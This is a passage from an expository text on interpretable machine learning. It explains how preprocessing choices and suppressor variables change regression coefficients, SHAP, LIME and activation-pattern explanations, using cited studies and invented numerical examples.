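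Tierney and colleagues (2021) automated such analyses in *Leveraging vibration of effects analysis for robust discovery in observational biomedical data science*. Their program fits millions of models and, when the results conflict, looks for the features responsible. Knowing those features is more useful than counting reversals, because an expert can then ask whether each one is a confounder, a mediator or a common effect.

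Klau and colleagues (2021) compared this variation with the variation from sampling and from measurement error in *Examining the robustness of observational associations to model, measurement and sampling uncertainty with the vibration of effects framework*. Recruiting more people for a study reduces the variation from sampling, but two models with different features will still estimate different quantities.

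## Can preparing the data differently change the explanation but not the predictions?

Lipton's warning also covers preprocessing, which is what a developer does to the data before fitting a model, such as scaling features, coding categories, combining variables and filling gaps. Some of these steps change a linear model's coefficients without changing any predictions. This happens with plain least squares when each new feature is a weighted sum of the old ones plus a constant, and the developer could recover the old features from the new ones in the same way. Steps that discard information, or that alter the effect of a penalty used in training, change the predictions too.

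### Recodings that leave every prediction unchanged

Suppose a model estimates systolic blood pressure from age and from x, the daily salt intake in grams:

ŷ = b − 2x + c·age + 0.1·x·age

The coefficient of x is −2, so salt seems to lower blood pressure. The developer now centres age at 50 by replacing it with a = age − 50. Since 0.1·x·age = 0.1·x·a + 5x, the coefficient of x becomes −2 + 5 = +3, but every estimate stays the same.

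In both versions, an extra gram of salt changes the estimate by −2 + 0.1 × age. The −2 is the effect at age 0, and the +3 is the effect at age 50. If the study included only adults, the −2 describes people who were not in it, and estimated blood pressure rises with salt for everyone over 20. Centring also changes the significance test that statistical programs print beside the coefficient, which then tests whether the effect is zero at age 50 instead of age 0.

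Differencing can have a similar result. Suppose a risk score equals −x₁ + 3x₂, where x₁ is a patient's weight last year and x₂ is the weight this year. If the developer replaces x₂ with the gain, d = x₂ − x₁, the same score is

−x₁ + 3(d + x₁) = 2x₁ + 3d

The coefficient of last year's weight changes from −1 to +2. If two patients weigh the same this year, the one who was heavier last year has gained less and gets a lower score. If two patients have gained the same amount, the one who was heavier last year is also heavier now and gets a higher score. If the developer keeps all three features, as Lipton and colleagues did with first values, last values and differences, least squares has no unique answer. Both formulas fit equally well, and so does any weighted average of them.

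The usual way to encode a categorical feature is to choose one category as the baseline and give each of the others a true-or-false column. Suppose patients stay an average of 10 days in hospital A, 12 in B and 15 in C.

| Comparison | Coefficient for A | Coefficient for B | Coefficient for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| with hospital A | none | +2 | +5 |
| with hospital C | −5 | −3 | none |
| with the average of the three means | −2.33 | −0.33 | +2.67 |

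Hospital B's coefficient is +2 if A is the baseline and −3 if C is, because patients in B stay two days longer than those in A and three days less than those in C. A reader who doesn't know the baseline cannot tell what either number means.

Some recodings do not change Shapley values. *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (2016) proves that the values stay the same if a developer transforms individual features reversibly. Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel (2021), in *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models*, extend this to explanations of single predictions. Changing a temperature from Celsius to Fahrenheit therefore makes no difference, provided the developer converts the model to match. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) calls this affine scale invariance and treats it as a desirable property of an attribution method.

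A recoding that mixes features or changes how many there are can change the explanation without changing the predictions. For a linear model, SHAP can score a feature as its coefficient times the difference between its value and the average. If the coefficients are −1 for last year's weight and 3 for this year's, a patient who is 10 kg heavier than average in both years gets scores of −10 and +30. If this year's weight is replaced by the gain since last year, the same patient gets +20 for last year's weight and 0 for the gain. Both pairs add up to 20 because the prediction is the same.

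Amoukou and colleagues found such a reversal when they explained a fixed predictor that used a category and three numerical features. They encoded the category as true-or-false columns and added up the columns' Shapley values. The sign of the total depended on whether they left out a baseline column, and it often differed from the sign they got without encoding the category.

Some attribution methods also compare each case with a baseline input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a finding by Sturmfels and colleagues about integrated gradients, a method that follows a model's output from a baseline to the actual input. For the same model and input, switching from a baseline of all zeros to a baseline of averages can flip the sign of most features' attributions. As with hospitals A and C, the two sets of attributions come from different comparisons, so neither is an error.

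Preprocessing can change the baseline without anyone noticing. If a model adds 0.5 per year of age, a 40-year-old gets +20 compared with age 0, but −10 compared with an average age of 60. Standardisation, which subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, turns the average age into zero. A program that always uses zero as its baseline therefore gives +20 before standardisation and −10 after it.

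### Scaling when training includes a penalty

In plain least squares, a developer who records height in centimetres instead of metres gets a coefficient one-hundredth as large, with the same sign and the same predictions. This is no longer true if the training penalises large coefficients:

lasso: minimise error + λ × (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|)

ridge: minimise error + λ × (w₁² + … + wₙ²)

The coefficient for height is smaller when height is in centimetres, so it adds less to the penalty, and training shrinks the effect of height less. Even the three recodings above can change the predictions under a penalty, because they change the sizes of the coefficients.

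Scaling can even reverse a coefficient's sign. In the invented vaccination data, plain least squares gives vaccination a coefficient of −0.031 when the model includes the indicator of high risk. Ridge regression with the mean squared error and a λ of 0.04, a strong penalty for 10,000 people, gives −0.017. If the developer then codes high risk as 0.1 instead of 1, the vaccination coefficient becomes +0.008. The risk indicator's coefficient would now have to be ten times as large to have the same effect, so the penalty nearly removes the indicator, and the model comes close to the one without it.

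Developers usually put all features on a common scale before applying a penalty, but they can do this in several ways. In *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression*, Larsson and Wallin (2025) fitted a lasso model to each of four datasets twice, once after standardising each feature and once after dividing it by its largest absolute value. Of the five largest coefficients in each standardised model, 20 in total, eight were exactly zero under the other scaling, including all five in one dataset. The other 12 kept the same sign.

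True-or-false features have no obvious scale. Larsson and Wallin derived how the lasso treats them in the simple case of uncorrelated features and no noise. Let q be the share of people with the feature, so that its variance is v = q(1 − q), and let s be the number by which the developer divides it. If the error is half the sum of the squared errors over n people, a positive effect β gets the estimate

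β − (λ/n) × s/v

or zero if this is negative. The table gives the estimates for a true effect of 1 and a λ/n of 0.1.

| Share of people with the feature | No scaling | Divided by standard deviation | Divided by variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 0 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| 2% | 0 | 0.29 | 0.90 |

The effect is 1 in every row, but the estimate falls as the feature becomes rarer under the two usual scalings. A reader of a lasso model with many true-or-false features, like the one for child-welfare screening, could therefore mistake a rare feature for an unimportant one. Dividing by the variance removes this bias but makes the estimates vary more from sample to sample. For ridge regression, dividing by the standard deviation is enough to remove it.

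### Forced sums and differences

A developer who replaces two features with their sum forces them to share one coefficient. Most people would expect it to lie between the two separate coefficients. Haynes (2005), in *The Empirical Trap of Sign Reversals with Equality Restrictions*, showed that this holds when the features are positively correlated or uncorrelated, but can fail when they are negatively correlated. On average, the shared coefficient is

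w₁β₁ + w₂β₂, where w₁ = (Var(x₁) + Cov(x₁, x₂)) / Var(x₁ + x₂)

and w₂ has the same form. The weights add up to 1, but one of them is negative if the covariance is negative and larger in size than that feature's variance.

For example, suppose weekly food spending rises by 50 cents per dollar of food vouchers and by 5 cents per dollar of wages. The standard deviation of wages is three times that of vouchers, and their correlation is −2/3 because poorer households get more vouchers. If the variance of vouchers is 1, that of wages is 9, the covariance is −2 and the variance of the sum is 1 + 9 − 4 = 6. The weights on the two effects are −1/6 for vouchers and 7/6 for wages, so the coefficient of total income is −0.083 + 0.058 = −0.025. Income seems to reduce food spending although both of its parts increase it. This happens because households with a higher total tend to have fewer vouchers,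 which have the larger effect per dollar.

Subtracting positively correlated features carries the same risk. In the weight example, the developer kept last year's weight alongside the gain, so the model could still represent both effects, which it could not have done with the gain alone. Economists often use the difference between a domestic and a foreign figure as a single feature, and the two figures usually rise and fall together. Haynes cites earlier work with Stone in which higher US income increased US imports and higher foreign income increased US exports, as expected. But when the model used only the difference between the two incomes, a larger difference appeared to reduce imports minus exports.

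The same problem can affect composite features such as "participation" in an online course. If students who post more in the forum watch fewer videos, a score that adds up posts and videos watched may have a negative coefficient even when both activities are associated with better grades.

### Bands, logarithms and missing values

Dividing a feature into bands makes a model treat everyone in a band alike, which can also affect the coefficients of other features. If a model of flu adjusts for age only with an "over 65" column, vaccinated people over 65 may still be older than unvaccinated people over 65, and the vaccination coefficient then includes the effect of that remaining age difference. Incomplete medical records had a similar effect in the invented population.

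Taking the logarithm of a feature changes the unit of its coefficient w. Doubling the feature then always adds 0.69w to the estimate, whether it rises from 1 to 2 or from 100 to 200. Taking the logarithm of the outcome can reverse a coefficient's sign. Suppose one clinic treats two patients for $4,000 each, and another treats one for $1,000 and one for $9,000. A hospital planning its budget needs the average in dollars, which is $1,000 higher at the second clinic, so that clinic's coefficient in a model of cost is positive. In a model of log cost, its coefficient is negative, at ln(3,000/4,000), or −0.29, because averaging the logarithms and converting back to dollars gives $4,000 for the first clinic and $3,000 for the second.

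For missing values, the answer depends on whether the model has a companion feature that marks them. The glucose example had a coefficient of 0.02 per unit and a coefficient of 1.8 for a missing test, with gaps filled by zero. If the developer fills the gaps with 100 instead, the predictions stay the same, but the coefficient for a missing test becomes 1.8 − 0.02 × 100 = −0.2. A missing test seems to raise the risk compared with a reading of 0, which no living patient has, and to lower it slightly compared with a reading of 100.

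Without the companion feature, the filled-in value changes the model. For example, three patients have glucose readings of 80, 100 and 120 and risk scores of 1.6, 2.0 and 2.4, and a fourth, who was too ill to be tested, has a score of 3.0. If the developer enters 100 for the fourth patient, the coefficient of glucose is 0.02, the same as in a model fitted to the other three alone. If the developer enters 0, the coefficient is −0.007.

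### Measured effects on coefficients

Klau, Schönbrodt and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing the vibration of effects due to model, data pre-processing, and sampling*, measured how much preprocessing matters in practice, using an online personality survey with 84,045 complete records. They used logistic regression to relate personality traits to outcomes such as being in a relationship. They varied the analysis in three ways:

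- fitting 1,024 models with different control features, all including age and gender
- preparing the data in 384 ways, by changing the treatment of outliers, the inclusion of minors and people outside the US, the scoring of personality and the cut-offs for smoking, physical activity and education
- drawing 1,000 random halves of the data

For each kind of variation, they divided the odds ratio at the 99th percentile by the one at the 1st, so a result of 1 means no variation. The table gives the results for 50,000 people.

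| Source of variation | Neuroticism and relationship status | Extraversion and physical activity |
|---|---|---|
| Control features | 1.12 | 1.10 |
| Preprocessing | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Random halves | 1.05 | 1.05 |

With 500 people, random sampling had the most influence, at about 1.8 for both associations. With larger samples, its influence fell towards 1, but the influence of preprocessing did not.

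These variations are small, and whether they could reverse the sign of an association depended on how close it was to zero. Extraversion was associated with more physical activity in every analysis of 5,000 people or more. For neuroticism, different choices of control features produced statistically significant results in both directions even in the full sample, where different preprocessing choices produced only negative or non-significant results.

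For conscientiousness and education, preprocessing accounted for 97.8% of the variation that came from the researchers' choices. Nearly all of this came from one decision, whether to count current students as highly educated. That decision changes what the outcome means, so a change in the coefficient is unsurprising. Klau and colleagues also acknowledge that such percentages depend on which options the researchers try, and that the number of possible options is unlimited.

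### Measured effects on SHAP values

Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, tested the effects of preprocessing on boosted-tree models. One model used US census data for 46,144 people in Virginia to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. When they retrained it with age grouped into bands, age's importance rank changed by up to 20 places for some people. Where age had been the most important feature, it often fell by three to five places. A shift of 20 places is less dramatic than it sounds, because the data had only eight features and the ranking must have counted the true-or-false column for each category separately.

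In other experiments, Hwang and colleagues kept the model fixed and changed only the data it received. For one person, replacing exact age with the median of one of 12 age bands moved age from first to fifth in importance. They warn that a lender could use this to hide discrimination from an auditor, and they wrote a program that searches for the band edges that make age look least important. In a second dataset, on public health insurance, merging White and Black people into one category brought the importance of race close to zero.

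With such a disguise, the explanation may no longer match the decision. When age was split into only two bands, 11% of the explanations in the income data added up to a different decision from the model's original one. This share fell to about 5% with seven bands, and it was at most 2% when racial categories were merged instead.

Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, added a control for chance. The usual programs for SHAP and for LIME, which fits a simple linear model around a single case, rely on random sampling, so their scores vary slightly between runs. Patel trained a random forest on a similar income dataset and then, without retraining the model, replaced each age with the midpoint of its band. He compared the resulting changes in age's SHAP value for 120 people with the changes from just rerunning SHAP.

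| Age bands | Decisions that changed | Median change in age's SHAP value, as a multiple of the change from a rerun | Same decision, but a larger change than in 95% of reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of equal width | 5.8% | 59 | 94% |
| 5 of equal width | 1.7% | 9.1 | 73% |
| 10 of equal width | 0.8% | 3.4 | 52% |
| 3 with equal numbers of people | 1.7% | 17 | 90% |
| 5 with equal numbers of people | 3.3% | 9.9 | 85% |
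| 10 with equal numbers of people | 0.8% | 2.4 | 45% |

The multiples are large partly because SHAP's results vary so little between reruns. With three bands of equal width, the median change was about 2 percentage points of predicted probability. With ten bands, it was about a tenth of a point, too small for an applicant to notice. The order of the features barely changed, and the top three were usually the same. For LIME, the change exceeded the variation between reruns in only two of the six cases.

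Patel's results are milder than those of Hwang and colleagues, perhaps because he treated each category as one feature and reported medians, while they emphasised the largest shifts. He tested only one feature of one dataset. He also proved that applying SHAP to the fixed model with banded ages gives exactly the same scores as applying it to the original model with each age replaced by the midpoint of its band, both for the person being explained and for the people they are compared with. The explanation is therefore correct for people whose ages differ slightly from the real ones.

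### Readers who know the coding

If the predictions stay the same, recoding is only a change of notation for a statistician with the full documentation. Knowing that age is centred at 50, they can convert the salt coefficient from +3 back to −2 by subtracting 50 × 0.1. If they know the baseline hospital, they can work out every other comparison. Centring may even help, since the effect of salt at age 50 is more useful than the effect at age 0.

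But users rarely get that documentation. In *Enhancing SHAP Explainability for Diagnostic and Prognostic ML Models in Alzheimer Disease* (2026), the names of scaled features begin with "scaler_", and the names of columns that mark a category as true or false begin with "ohe_". A doctor who understands the first prefix knows that the value was rescaled, but still needs the average and the standard deviation to convert it back. The researchers also filled gaps in categories with the most common category, and users can't tell from either prefix which values were filled in.

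Hwang and colleagues give the example of a chart for a non-smoker that lists both "smoker=yes" being false and "smoker=no" being true as reasons for a low risk of lung cancer. A reader may count this one fact as two reasons. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) describes a design that prevents this by making the preprocessing part of the model, so that SHAP scores the original features. This design doesn't help if someone computed a difference or a total before the data reached the model.

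In the lender example, the auditor receives data that the lender has already prepared, so never learns the original ages. Researchers reading each other's papers have a similar problem. Klau and colleagues cite an experiment in which several teams answered the same question with the same data, and no two teams got the same number of cases. Most of the decisions behind those differences would probably not have appeared in a published paper.

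The reply also applies only to recodings that leave the model unchanged. If a developer has grouped age into three bands or shrunk a rare feature's coefficient to zero, even a reader who knows exactly what the developer did cannot calculate the other version's coefficients from the reported ones. The reader would need the original data and would have to train the model again.

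## Does a non-zero weight mean that the feature is informative about the outcome?

A linear model can give a large weight to a feature that has no association with the outcome. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, illustrate this with a very small case. The outcome z is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the model has two features:

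x₁ = z + η

x₂ = η

Here η is random noise independent of z. The best model is x₁ − x₂, which is always right because it equals (z + η) − η = z. Its weights are 1 and −1, so x₂ has as large a weight as x₁ even though x₂ alone contains no information about z.

Suppose the noise is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A model that uses only x₁ gets 84% of cases right, and a model that uses only x₂ gets 50%, which is chance. A model that uses both features gets 100%.

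A shopkeeper wants to know how much honey is in a jar. Heavy jars hold no more honey than light ones, so the weight of the empty jar doesn't help predict the amount by itself. But the shopkeeper has to subtract it from the weight of the full jar to find the amount. The empty jar's weight is a suppressor variable, a feature that has no association with the outcome but improves prediction by removing noise from another feature.

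If two features x and z are standardised and x has no correlation with the outcome, the coefficient of x in a model that contains both is −ρr₂ / (1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the features and r₂ is the correlation of z with the outcome. This coefficient is non-zero whenever ρ and r₂ are both non-zero. The same mechanism causes sign reversals, in which the coefficient of x is non-zero without z and adding z moves it past zero.

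### Blood pressure and age

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure normally rises with age, so a model may need age to judge whether a reading is high.

To put invented numbers on this, suppose that healthy people have an average systolic blood pressure of 100 + 0.5 × age, that the disease adds 20, and that it is equally common at every age. If readings vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 10, the best model is

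log odds of disease = b + 0.2 × blood pressure − 0.1 × age

The model uses age to correct the blood pressure reading. A reading of 130 is 15 above the healthy average for a person of 30, but 5 below it for a person of 70. Because of this correction, ten more years of age divide the odds of disease by about 2.7, which could be mistaken for a protective effect of age.

The age coefficient is correct as a comparison between people with the same blood pressure, but it does not describe what happens as people get older. Over ten years, a person's blood pressure rises by 5 on average, which adds 1 to the log odds, while the age term subtracts 1, so the two changes cancel on average.

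### How large the weight can be

In a more general version of the small case, which Haufe and colleagues introduced in 2014, the noise in the two features is correlated but not identical. Let s₁ and s₂ be the standard deviations of the noise in x₁ and x₂, and c the correlation between the two noises. The weights of the best linear classifier are

w₁ = α and w₂ = −α × c × s₁/s₂, where α = 1 / √(1 + (c × s₁/s₂)²)

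The factor α only scales the weights so that their squares add up to 1. The term c × s₁/s₂ is the slope for estimating the noise in x₁ from x₂, so the model subtracts its best estimate of that noise from x₁. If c is zero, x₂ contains no information about that noise and gets no weight.

With c = −0.8, s₁ = 1 and s₂ = 0.39, the weights are 0.44 for x₁ and 0.90 for x₂. A reader who ranked the features by weight would conclude that the suppressor, x₂, is about twice as important as x₁, the only feature related to the outcome. Wilming and colleagues use this example to show that looking only at the top-ranked features does not solve the problem.

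The example is striking partly because of the features' units. If the developer standardises both features, the ratio of the suppressor's weight to its partner's has the same size as the correlation between the features, which is 0.57 here. A pure suppressor in a standardised two-feature model can therefore never have a larger weight than its partner. But 0.57 is still far from zero, and collecting more data would not reduce it, since these are the weights of the best possible linear model.

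### The statistical association property

Haufe and colleagues think that people who hear that a feature is "important" assume it is related to the outcome. They turn this assumption into a test for feature attribution methods, which give each feature an importance score. A method has the statistical association property if every feature with a non-zero score is statistically associated with the outcome. If the scores are estimates, the condition applies only to scores that differ significantly from zero.

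Under this property, a method must not give a non-zero score to an unassociated feature, but it may give a zero score to an associated one, for example because the model does not use it. Haufe and colleagues consider the property necessary, though not sufficient, for most uses of these scores, such as checking a model against medical knowledge, discovering new causes of disease or deciding what to change to improve an outcome. Without it, a doctor who sees a high score for age in the blood-pressure model may reject a good model or look for a link between age and the disease.

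The property considers each feature separately, which makes it too strict for some purposes. Suppose half of the population carries gene variant A, half carries variant B independently of A, and people get a disease if they carry exactly one of the two. Half of the people with variant A get the disease, and so do half of those without it. The same is true of variant B. Neither variant on its own is associated with the disease, so a method with the property must give both a score of zero, even though together they determine who gets the disease. Haufe and colleagues mention finding unknown genetic interactions as one purpose of explanation methods, and a method with this property would miss interactions like this.

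### Permutation importance and LIME

Permutation importance measures how much shuffling one feature's values among the cases worsens a model's performance. Shuffling breaks the feature's connection with the outcome and with the other features, but keeps its overall distribution. In the small example, shuffling x₁ reduces accuracy from 100% to 50%. Shuffling x₂, the suppressor, reduces it to 76%, which gives x₂ a high score. Accuracy falls below the 84% that a model without x₂ achieves because the model now subtracts the wrong noise.

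LIME explains a case by making many slightly altered copies of it, recording the original model's output for each, and fitting a linear model to these outputs, with the closest copies given the most influence. The linear model's weights are the explanation. If the original model is already linear, these weights are approximately proportional to the original ones, so in the small case LIME gives x₁ and x₂ scores of equal size and opposite sign.

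Researchers often test such explanations by removing the features with the highest scores and checking whether the model's performance drops. Removing a suppressor worsens performance, so the test counts a high score for a suppressor as correct. As Wilming and colleagues point out, such tests are themselves a way of measuring importance and have the same weakness.

### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the winnings of a team among its players. When applied to a model, they usually average a feature's effect on the expected output, but researchers can replace the expected output with any other value function v, which assigns a number to every set of features. For two features, the score of x₂ is

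½ [v(x₂) − v(no features)] + ½ [v(x₁ and x₂) − v(x₁)]

SHAP uses the model's expected output when only the features in a given set are known. To calculate it, the program has to fill in the unknown features. It can draw their values from the whole dataset regardless of the known features, which gives the marginal expectation, or only from cases that match the known features, which gives the conditional expectation. Most programs use the marginal version or something close to it because it is easier to compute.

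Value functions can also describe a whole dataset. One option is R², the share of the outcome's variance that a set of features explains. A researcher can train a separate model for each set, or train one model with all the features and divide its R² into one part per feature. Each part equals the feature's standardised weight times its correlation with the outcome.

The table applies all four value functions to the small case. The first two rows explain the prediction for a single data point with a signal of 1 and a noise of −1, so x₁ = 0 and x₂ = −1. The last two rows describe the whole dataset.

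| Value function | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal expectation | 0 | 1 |
| Conditional expectation | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| R², a separate model for each set | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| R², one model divided into parts | 1 | 0 |

The scores add up to 1 in every row, but the suppressor's share ranges from all of the credit to none. The first row follows the model's arithmetic. The output is 0 − (−1) = 1, and x₁ adds nothing because its value is exactly average. The second row reflects what a person could infer from the features. An x₁ of 0 is equally likely with either signal, and x₂ alone gives no information about the signal, but someone who knows both values can tell that the signal is 1. Giving each feature half the credit is a reasonable way to describe this, although it violates the statistical association property.

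### Which methods give suppressors a score

Wilming and colleagues derived formulas for the scores that common methods produce in the two-feature problem with correlated noise. The table groups the methods by whether they give the suppressor a non-zero score.

| Non-zero score for the suppressor | Zero score for the suppressor |
|---|---|
| Weights and gradients | Activation pattern |
| Permutation importance | Marginal plots |
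| Partial dependence plots | FIRM, a ranking measure from 2009 |
| LIME | Shapley values with R² divided into parts |
| SHAP, marginal and conditional | |
| Integrated gradients | |
| Counterfactual explanations | |

A partial dependence plot shows the average output when a program sets one feature to a given value for everyone. A marginal plot shows the average output for the people who actually have that value. A counterfactual explanation describes the smallest change that would reverse a decision. In the small case, that change alters x₂ as much as x₁. Someone who made this change could alter the model's output, but changing x₂ would have no effect on z.

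The methods on the right differ from the others in that they relate the outcome or the model's output to one feature at a time, and a suppressor is useful only in combination with another feature. Wilming and colleagues attribute the success of these methods to their use of the correlations in the training data, but this cannot be the whole reason, because the conditional version of SHAP also uses those correlations.

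The formulas apply to a linear model with two features, one of which has no association with the outcome. In real data, most suppressors probably have some association with it. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that the correct score is unclear in that case.

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) tested more features, using 100 simulated datasets of 1,000 images, each 8 by 8 pixels. The two classes of image differed only in the upper left and lower left corners. A strong noise pattern affected the upper left and upper right corners, so pixels in the upper right could help a model remove noise from the upper left.

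The researchers trained linear classifiers and checked whether each explanation method ranked the pixels related to the class above the others. Even when the classifiers were almost always right, the AUC of LIME and permutation importance stayed at about 0.6, close to the 0.5 expected from a random ranking. SHAP did moderately well, and activation patterns came close to 1. Permutation importance and some other methods scored the upper right corner, which contained only noise, higher than the lower left corner, which contained only signal.

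This benchmark favours activation patterns because the researchers defined the correct pixels as those associated with the class, and for this kind of data, an activation pattern estimates that association. The result shows that LIME and permutation importance do not reliably find associated features, but it doesn't test how well any method describes the classifier's calculation.

### Activation patterns

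Haufe and colleagues proposed activation patterns in 2014 for brain imaging, where researchers had been interpreting the weights of linear models as maps of brain activity. A model that detects epileptic seizures, for example, may give a large weight to a sensor over a healthy region because the sensor picks up noise that also affects the diseased region. The activation pattern replaces the weight of each feature with

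aⱼ = Cov(xⱼ, ŷ) / Var(ŷ)

where ŷ is the model's output. This is the slope of a regression that runs in the opposite direction from the model, so aⱼ is the average change in the feature per unit of the output.

In the small case, the output is ŷ = x₁ − x₂ = z, which has a variance of 1. The signal and the noise are independent, so

a₁ = Cov(z + η, z) / 1 = 1

a₂ = Cov(η, z) / 1 = 0

The pattern therefore gives the suppressor a score of zero. In the blood-pressure example, age also gets zero, because people with a high estimated risk are no older or younger than average.

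Activation patterns avoid much of the fragility that Lipton warned about by giving up the comparison with other features held fixed. Because least-squares errors are uncorrelated with the model's features, Cov(xⱼ, ŷ) equals Cov(xⱼ, y), the feature's plain covariance with the outcome. Adding another feature can scale all the scores equally by changing Var(ŷ), but it cannot change their signs.

This makes the pattern misleading when there is a confounder. In the invented flu population, vaccination has a positive covariance with flu because high-risk people get vaccinated more often. Vaccination therefore gets a positive score even in the model that includes risk status, where vaccination's coefficient of −0.031 correctly shows that the vaccine protects people. A researcher who wants to know which features are associated with the outcome can use activation patterns, but a patient deciding whether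 to get vaccinated needs the coefficient.

### PatternGAM and PatternLocal

Additive models have the same problem, since a suppressor can get a steep curve. Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models*, adapted activation patterns to these models. Their method, PatternGAM, starts from the covariance between the height of a feature's curve, fⱼ, and the model's total output on the scale of the link function g:

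aⱼ = Cov(fⱼ, g(ŷ)) / Var(g(ŷ))

These values are hard to compare because the curves can have any scale. In slides on the method, Clark and colleagues therefore describe fitting a separate logistic regression for each feature, with the height of its curve, fⱼ, as the only input. The regression gives a corrected curve, bⱼfⱼ + dⱼ. If the feature is a pure suppressor, bⱼ is close to zero and the corrected curve is almost flat. If the model uses an informative feature in the opposite direction from that feature's own association with the outcome, bⱼ is negative and turns the curve upside down.

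Clark and colleagues applied PatternGAM to MIMIC-IV, a large collection of hospital records, to explain predictions of death. They found features that the model used in the opposite direction from their association with death, features that predicted death on their own but that the model hardly used, and pure suppressors. They also report that PatternGAM did significantly better than popular attribution methods and the uncorrected curves on XAI-TRIS, a benchmark of simulated images. But bⱼ and dⱼ can only stretch, flip or shift a curve, so if a feature is informative at low values and a suppressor at high values, no single bⱼ corrects both parts. The corrected curves also no longer add up to the model's prediction.

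*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends the idea to models of any kind with a method called PatternLocal. PatternLocal starts with the small linear model that LIME or a similar method produces for one case. It calculates this model's output for nearby training cases, then computes an activation pattern from those cases, giving the closest ones the most influence.

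Gjølbye and colleagues illustrate how an uninformative feature can get a non-zero weight. Their example has two independent signals, s₁ and s₂, and three features: x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d, where d is noise. The outcome is positive if the signals have the same sign. For s₁ = 1 and s₂ = 2, a local linear approximation of the best classifier has the weights 2, 1 and −1, up to a common factor, although x₃ contains only noise. If the signals have a variance of 1, PatternLocal gives the scores 2, 1 and 0.

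Like the two gene variants, x₁ and x₂ in this example are not individually associated with the outcome. PatternLocal still gives them non-zero scores, so it finds the right features only by violating the statistical association property.

The calculation also uses the covariances of the whole dataset, although PatternLocal is supposed to use only nearby cases. If the neighbourhood is small and equally wide in all directions, the features are almost uncorrelated within it. The pattern is then nearly proportional to the original weights, 2, 1 and −1, and the suppressor again has a non-zero score. The correction works only if the neighbourhood is wide enough to preserve the correlation between the noise in x₁ and x₃, but a wide neighbourhood gives a less accurate description of the model around a single case.

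The researchers compared eleven methods on XAI-TRIS, a benchmark of 64×64-pixel images of block shapes hidden in noise. They measured how far each method's scores were from the true position of the shapes, and what share of the scores fell outside them. PatternLocal was clearly best in most non-linear tasks. The exception was a task with shifted and rotated shapes and correlated noise, where two simple edge-detection filters did as well or better. These filters do not use the model, so a method can score well on this benchmark without explaining anything about the model.

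Edges are less distinct in brain scans with artificial lesions. The filters failed on the example scans that Gjølbye and colleagues show, and PatternLocal matched the lesions better than LIME did. The researchers also report physiologically plausible explanations for recordings of brain activity during imagined movements.

PatternLocal needs enough representative training data near each case, which may be unavailable for privacy reasons. It also needs each feature to mean roughly the same thing in every case, which is realistic for standardised medical scans but not for holiday photographs, where the same pixel may show a face in one picture and the sky in another. For every method compared, the researchers chose the settings that gave results closest to the known correct answers on a separate set of images. This makes the comparison fair, but a doctor with a real scan has no correct answers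 to use for choosing the settings.

### True to the model or true to the data

Haufe and colleagues conclude that no trained model, however simple, has an unambiguous interpretation unless the reader knows the causal structure of its training data. They apply this to linear models, additive models and decision trees, as well as to methods that explain black boxes. For example, suppose a model computes x₁ − x₂. If x₂ is pure noise that also affects x₁, the second weight removes that noise. If x₁ is a household's income and x₂ is its spending, and the two are independent, the same formula gives the household's savings, and both features are informative. The weights are identical, so a reader needs to know how the data arose to tell the cases apart. Zhang and colleagues draw a milder conclusion about additive models, asking for restraint in calling them interpretable.

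Other researchers are more interested in the model than in the data. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019) that an explanation added afterwards can misrepresent what a black box computes. A linear model with few features doesn't need a separate explanation, even if one of the features is a suppressor, because its weights are part of the calculation itself. In the small case, the weight of −1 means that the output falls by 1 when x₂ rises by 1 and x₁ stays the same.

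Researchers disagree in a similar way about the two versions of SHAP. Suppose a lender's model uses only income, but the data also include an identical second column, which has a weight of zero in the model. The conditional version divides the credit equally between the two columns, because either one is enough to determine the output. The marginal version gives the unused column no credit. According to Wilming and colleagues, Janzing and colleagues recommend the marginal version and consider the conditional one flawed. Hugh Chen and colleagues conclude in their 2020 paper *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice depends on the application.

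Chen and colleagues' answer fits the two definitions of importance in the image study by Wilming and colleagues. A feature can be important because it influences the model's output, which in the small case is true of both x₁ and x₂, or because it is associated with the outcome, which is true only of x₁. A scientist looking for signs of a disease needs the features associated with the outcome. A developer who wants to delete unused columns needs to know which features influence the output, because deleting x₂ on the grounds that its activation pattern is zero would reduce accuracy from 100% to 84%.

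Haufe and colleagues are therefore right about claims that go beyond the formula, including most of what users want to know. But their conclusion is too broad if it also covers the statement that the model subtracts x₂, because that statement is unambiguous no matter how the data arose. This difference matches Räz's distinction between understanding a model and using it to understand the world.

### A protected attribute with a non-zero weight

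Both positions can be tested on a hiring model that includes a protected attribute, such as sex or ethnic origin. Suppose two firms each train a model to predict a candidate's future performance rating from a test score and membership of group B, and both get the same formula:

estimated rating = score − 10 × (1 for group B, 0 for everyone else)

At the first firm, people in group B have more practice with this kind of test and score 10 points higher than equally able people outside the group. The ratings are fair and both groups are equally able on average, so group membership has no association with the rating. It is a suppressor, which the model uses to remove the effect of practice from the score. This adjustment makes the model appear to penalise group B.

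At the second firm, the test is fair, but supervisors have been rating people in group B 10 points lower than equally able colleagues, so the weight reproduces the supervisors' prejudice.

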